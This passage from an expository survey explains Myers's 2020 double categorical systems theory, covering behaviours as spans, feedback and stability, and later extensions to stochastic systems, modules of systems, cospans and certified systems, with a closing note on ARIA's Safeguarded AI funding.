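Myers connects this with Willems's behavioural approach to control theory, in which a system consists of its trajectories and the variables they expose. Willems doesn't divide these variables into inputs and outputs. Systems interact by sharing variables, so joining two systems means keeping the pairs of trajectories that agree on the shared variables. Spans describe this well because they record which signals match but not which system supplied them. *A categorical approach to open and interconnected dynamical systems* (2015) had already used spans in this tradition, though with matrices as the two maps. These spans represent exactly the controllable systems among the linear ones it studies.

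Corollary 6.3 makes the connection precise using the behaviour types that Schultz and Spivak introduced in *Temporal Type Theory* (2019). A behaviour type assigns to each length of time the set of behaviours that last that long. We can restrict a behaviour to a shorter stretch of time, and we can glue two behaviours if they agree where they overlap. Mathematicians call such an assignment a sheaf. The corollary sends each open system of differential equations to the behaviour type of its solutions, with a map from the solutions to the signals they expose. Plugging variables into parameters then becomes a case of sharing variables.

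Myers only sketches the proof. A solution of length ℓ is a covariant morphism from a clock that runs on the interval (0, ℓ) and exposes the time, so Theorem 6.2 applies to each length separately. Maps between clocks of different lengths provide the restrictions. Finally, solutions glue because whether a function solves a differential equation depends only on what it does near each moment.

### What happens with feedback

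In the last example, we could solve for x without knowing y. In the salt tanks from Vagner and colleagues' paper, each tank feeds the other. Holding the outside supply fixed, we can solve for the steady state of each tank in terms of what arrives from the other:

Q₁ = 15 + 0.75 Q₂

Q₂ = 15 + 0.5 Q₁

Each equation describes infinitely many steady states, one for every possible inflow, and the two sets of states match only at Q₁ = 42 and Q₂ = 36. In a finite example, we could go through all the signals and keep those that match. Here the signals are real numbers, so the matrix is infinite and "adding up the matching entries" means solving the two equations together. The theorem identifies the steady states of the whole with the solutions of these equations, but we still have to solve them.

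The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the matching conditions have a solution. For example, the system x′ = i − x, with x exposed, has exactly one steady state for each constant input i, at x = i. If a lens feeds back i = x + 1, the equation becomes x′ = 1 and there are no steady states. If it feeds back i = x, the equation becomes x′ = 0 and every state is steady. The matching conditions are x = x + 1 in the first case and x = x in the second, so the theorem gives the right answer in both, but the number of steady states depends on the wiring as well as the part.

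Trajectories can also disappear when we add feedback. For any smooth signal i, the equation x′ = i has a solution for all time. But if we feed back i = x², we get the earlier example x′ = x², and some of its solutions don't exist for all time.

Stability needs more information still. Spivak considers the system

x′ = 2x − 3b + a

with output x. If we hold a and b constant, its steady state is unstable, because a small displacement grows at rate 2. If the output feeds back into b, the equation becomes x′ = −x + a, and displacements shrink. Wiring has made an unstable steady state stable, so a list of the parts' steady states, even one that marks which are stable, can't tell us which steady states of the whole are stable. Spivak shows that it is enough to keep three derivatives at each steady state: the velocity's with respect to the state, the velocity's with respect to the inputs, and the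 readout's with respect to the state. In this case they give 2 + (−3) × 1 = −1.

### Could this speed up numerical work?

Myers suggests that the theorem might help approximate large systems with many copies of the same part. One would approximate the part's solutions once, in terms of its parameters, and then substitute these approximations into one another according to the wiring. In the paper, Myers leaves whether this is viable to future work, and in slides from June 2020 asks, "does this work?"

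The steady states of a system of finite machines can be computed from those of its parts, as the chain of eight machines shows. The size of a steady-state matrix depends on how many values the wires can carry, so adding hidden states to a machine doesn't enlarge it. Trajectories are harder because a machine with two possible inputs has 2ⁿ input sequences of length n, and a table of its responses soon becomes larger than the machine's own description. The inputs to a differential equation are functions of time, and no finite table covers them all. A practical method would have to be limited to a manageable family of signals, and with feedback it would also have to find signals for which the connected inputs and outputs match. The theorem concerns exact solutions and gives no bound on how errors in the parts affect the whole.

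One approximation, Euler's method, is exactly compatible with wiring. Spivak proves that applying it to each part and then wiring the results gives the same automaton as wiring the differential equations and then applying it. The steady states are also the same for every step size ε, because s = s + εu(s, i) holds exactly when u(s, i) = 0. But this saves no work in computing trajectories, since either order requires evaluating every copy of every part at every step.

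## What has later double categorical systems theory built on the paper?

Myers expanded the 2020 abstract into a book, *Categorical Systems Theory*, which has been available as an unfinished draft since 2021. Its publisher, the Topos Institute, describes it on its website as an open-access book on modelling complex systems with category theory. In Chapter 5, Myers treats the 2020 theorem's assignment of signals, spans and behaviours as a single map from one theory of systems to another.

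The book also covers representing systems that hide some of their state, for which this map may only be lax. In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, Libkind and Myers (2025) think lax cases are still useful, because one can derive some of the whole's behaviours from the parts and then study the difference between these and all of its behaviours.

If the readout of the representing system has a right inverse, different matched behaviours cannot merge, because the representing system then produces every one of its possible outputs. A corollary on Capucci's slides about these cases is that, under the same condition, the whole has no behaviours beyond those that come from its parts. This is incorrect, because the two-state cycle with a single output has such a readout, and in the toggle example it gave two new behaviours.

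One representing system often isn't enough. A clock that counts forever can't describe a run that halts, so Capucci uses a family of clocks, one for each length n. The nth clock has states 0 to n and accepts one input at every state except the last, where it accepts none and so needs no next state. This relies on the 2020 paper's idea that the available inputs can depend on the output.

Maps between the clocks also carry information. A cycle of four states maps onto a cycle of two by going round it twice, and because of this map an orbit of length two also counts as one of length four. If we keep the behaviours for all the clocks and the maps between them, then for systems of Myers's form the whole family composes exactly when every clock in it has an invertible readout.

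### Random and nondeterministic machines

The 2020 definition covers Markov decision processes, but its behaviours are a poor fit for them. Take steady states. The one-state system has to stay where it is with probability 1, because there is only one probability distribution on a single point. A covariant morphism from it picks out a state s and an input i, and carries that distribution to the one that gives s probability 1. Compatibility with the update then requires

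u(s, i) = the distribution that gives s probability 1

So a steady state in this sense is a state that the process never leaves while the input is i. Probabilists usually want something else, a stationary distribution π, which stays the same when every state takes a random step:

π(t) = the sum over all states s of π(s) × (the probability of going from s to t)

Suppose the probability of sun tomorrow is 0.9 if today is sunny and 0.5 if today is rainy. No state is certain to repeat, so there are no steady states in the 2020 paper's sense. There is a stationary distribution, with probability 5/6 for sun and 1/6 for rain, since 5/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 5/6.

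Letting the map of states be random as well solves only part of the problem. A morphism from the one-state system is then a distribution that the update preserves, as we wanted. But a morphism from the counting clock becomes a list of distributions, one for each day, which doesn't determine how the days are related. In the stationary weather, two consecutive days are both sunny with probability 5/6 × 0.9 = 0.75. If we drew each day's weather independently, the probability would be 25/36, or about 0.69, but the list of distributions would be the same.

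Wang (2025), in *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory*, therefore requires a trajectory to include joint distributions on the states at different times. Wang notes that the book's examples of nondeterministic theories have problematic trajectories, which the book itself discusses. In Wang's construction, each update is a deterministic function of the state, the input and an extra parameter, which is later made random. In a weather model, for example, the parameter could be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and tomorrow is sunny if the number is below 0.9 after a sunny day or below 0.5 after a rainy one. A trajectory assigns joint distributions to stretches of time, and restricting the distribution for a longer stretch to a shorter one must give the distribution assigned to the shorter one. To keep track of these restrictions, Wang adds a third kind of arrow,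 making a triple category, and then builds a double category of systems from it.

Wiring raises a further difficulty, because the distributions for two parts don't determine a joint distribution for the whole. Let y be a fair coin toss that two parts share. Suppose x, in the first part, agrees with y with probability 0.9, and z, in the second, agrees with y with probability 0.8. Depending on how the disagreements overlap, x and z could agree with any probability from 0.7 to 0.9. Wang uses the conditional product:

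p(x, y, z) = f(x, y) × g(y, z) / h(y)

Here f and g are the joint distributions for the two parts, and h is the distribution of y, which must be the same in both. This makes x and z independent once we know y, so x and z agree with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Trajectories of the parts now give a trajectory of the whole, but only if we assume that the parts share no randomness except through the interface. For example, if the same storm disturbs both parts, it has to be among the signals they share.

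Lynch and colleagues stay closer to the 2020 framework and change the clock instead. They fix a probability space and a record of how much of the random outcome is known at each step. A state of their clock is a step number and an outcome. At each step, the clock adds one to the number and draws a new outcome that agrees with what was already known. They prove that covariant morphisms from this clock to a stochastic machine are exactly the random processes that follow the machine's transition probabilities. The stationary weather is now a trajectory if the probability space has enough randomness to generate it. The clock exposes its entire state, so the 2020 theorem on composition applies.

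One drawback is the fixed probability space, a kind of background universe that Wang wanted to avoid. Lynch and colleagues show how the behaviours change with the space, and that the behaviours form a sheaf once we identify processes that are equal with probability 1. Another drawback is that only the systems can be random, so noise on a wire has to be modelled as part of one of the systems the wire connects. Wang's lenses, by contrast, can carry random parameters of their own.

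For machines with several allowed next states and no probabilities, Lynch and colleagues use a clock that lengthens a list of choices at each step. The condition on morphisms is an equality, so the possible choices must lead to exactly the allowed next states. A morphism therefore covers every branch, whereas Capucci's looser condition allows it to follow a single path. Lynch and colleagues know of no standard definition to compare theirs with, and leave readers to judge whether it is useful.

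### Systems that aren't lenses

In the 2020 paper every system is a lens, which suits machines and differential equations but not diagrams such as Petri nets. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which consume tokens from some places and add them to others. One net might have a single transition that turns a susceptible person and an infected person into two infected people. Another might have one that turns an infected person into a recovered one. We combine the nets by gluing their places for infected people, without passing any outputs or inputs between them, and get a net with three places and two transitions.

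Libkind and Myers say their 2025 framework builds on the "double indexed" approach of the 2020 paper and its expansion in the book. They keep interfaces, interactions between interfaces, maps of each, and squares that represent compatibility between the maps. But they no longer require a system to be the same sort of thing as an interaction. They add an object that serves only as the starting point of systems. A system is an arrow from this object to an interface, and an interaction is an arrow from one interface to another. Composing a system with an interaction gives the rewired system.

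The interactions therefore act on the systems, much as matrices act on row vectors, and Libkind and Myers call the result a module of systems. The double category of interfaces and interactions is symmetric monoidal, which means that its interfaces and interactions can be placed side by side, in either order up to an invertible rearrangement. Systems in the module can be placed side by side in the same way.

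Lenses are now one of several kinds of interaction. Petri nets and similar diagrams interact by gluing, and Willems's systems interact by sharing variables. The 2020 paper used "doctrine" for a category of spaces with its bundles and the section T. This is now called a tangency, and a doctrine is now a uniform recipe that turns data of some type into theories of systems. For example, the doctrine of generalised Moore machines (automata whose output depends only on the state) takes any tangency and returns the theory of its systems, lenses and maps. Wang's citations show that the book draft already used "doctrine" in this broader way.

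In his 2025 slides *Towards a Foundation for General Systems Theory*, Myers compares systems theory with mathematical logic. In logic, an element belongs to a model, a model satisfies a theory, and a doctrine determines what sort of theory it is. Behaviours correspond to elements, systems to models, and theories of systems to logical theories.

The recipes also recover the older wiring diagrams. Given some types of variable, wiring diagrams are the lenses built using only the maps that every category with products must have. Those maps copy, discard and rearrange variables, so the lenses can route values but not compute with them. These diagrams are slightly more general than those of Vagner and colleagues, whose wires could not split.

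Myers and Libkind's conference abstract *A double barreled approach to composing dynamical systems and their morphisms* describes the technical groundwork for a theory of representable behaviour for open systems. For this theory, they needed to know when a module remains symmetric monoidal after restricting the systems and interactions it contains. They give a sufficient condition and use it to construct modules of open dynamical systems. These modules generalise the earlier work of Schultz, Spivak and Vasilakopoulou by including maps between systems with different interfaces. Such maps matter for behaviour because a clock seldom has the same interface as the system whose trajectories we want.

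### The cospan approach

Gluing has its own double categorical tradition, which Kenny Courser developed in a 2020 doctoral thesis and Baez (2025) surveys in *Double Categories of Open Systems*. This work uses cospans, which are pairs of maps into a common object. The common object is the system, and the maps specify how a left and a right interface sit inside it. For an electrical circuit, the interfaces could be two sets of terminals. We compose two circuits by gluing the right-hand terminals of one to the left-hand terminals of the other.

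According to Baez, Courser arrived at double categories partly for convenience. Gluing three circuits together in different orders gives results that are isomorphic but not strictly equal, so circuits don't quite form a category. Courser first tried a bicategory, which allows for this, but the laws for placing systems side by side were tiring to check. Constructing a double category and applying a theorem of Michael Shulman to get the bicategory from it was easier. They later realized that the double category was closer to what they wanted, because it includes maps between interfaces.

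In what Baez calls the input-output paradigm, variables of one system affect variables of another without being directly affected in return. In the variable sharing paradigm, we identify variables of one system with variables of the other. Baez regards a strict division into inputs and outputs as natural mainly for engineered systems. In physics, if one system can affect another, the second can generally affect the first.

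The two Petri nets show what sharing makes easy. If infection happens at rate b and recovery at rate c, they correspond to the equations

S′ = −bSI, I′ = bSI

I′ = −cI, R′ = cI

When we identify the two variables called I, their rates of change add, giving I′ = bSI − cI. Neither model needed an input for the other's effect on I. With lenses, at least one would, so whoever builds it would have to plan for the connection. Baez describes a map from Petri nets with rates to differential equations that respects composition, so we get the same result whether we glue the nets and then write down the equations, or write down the equations and then glue them. The survey also covers software for public health modelling that uses these methods.

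Lenses work better when the direction of influence matters, or when the connection itself computes something, such as when the number of foxes sets the rabbits' death rate. They also keep a system separate from the pattern that connects it to others. In Courser's double categories, by contrast, a system is an arrow between two interfaces, and we connect systems by composing these arrows.

Libkind and Myers object that this obscures the patterns of composition and presupposes that interfaces divide cleanly into inputs and outputs. The second objection is weaker against cospans. Baez points out that the distinction between left and right can be purely conventional, and that wires in these double categories can bend, split and join. Several interfaces on one side can also count as a single interface. The first objection is stronger, and Baez partly accepts it, noting that operads handle more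 general patterns than joining systems end to end. Libkind and Myers don't ask anyone to give up cospans, and Myers's 2025 slides list structured and decorated cospans, the two main versions of the approach, under one of the new doctrines.

### Planned work and funding

Libkind and Myers plan to extend Chapter 5 of the book into a general theory of representable behaviour. One aim is to show that suitable assignments of behaviours to systems correspond to maps into the simplest form of Willems's theory, much as subsets of X correspond to functions from X to {true, false}. This would give one general reason why behaviours compose as spans.

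They also plan to study certified systems. A behaviour is a map out of a simple system, and a certificate can be a map into one. For example, if x′ = −x and V = x², then V′ = 2xx′ = −2V, so squaring is a covariant morphism to the system y′ = −2y. Solutions of y′ = −2y tend to zero, so x must as well. V is a Lyapunov function, a standard tool for proving stability. Most Lyapunov functions satisfy only an inequality, so a general treatment needs a looser condition on maps. A certified system would be a system together with a map of this sort, and wiring certified parts together would give a certified whole when the wiring is compatible with the maps. This corresponds to what engineers call assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part meets its specification if its neighbours meet theirs.

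The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, funded Libkind and Myers's work. Its Safeguarded AI programme set out to make AI systems whose safety people could check against a mathematical model of the world in which the systems act. Methods for assembling large models from parts and certifying the result could contribute to such a model. The mathematics does not depend on this use. Wang mentions safer AI as a potential application of compositional modelling, but calls it "still hypothetical at this stage".
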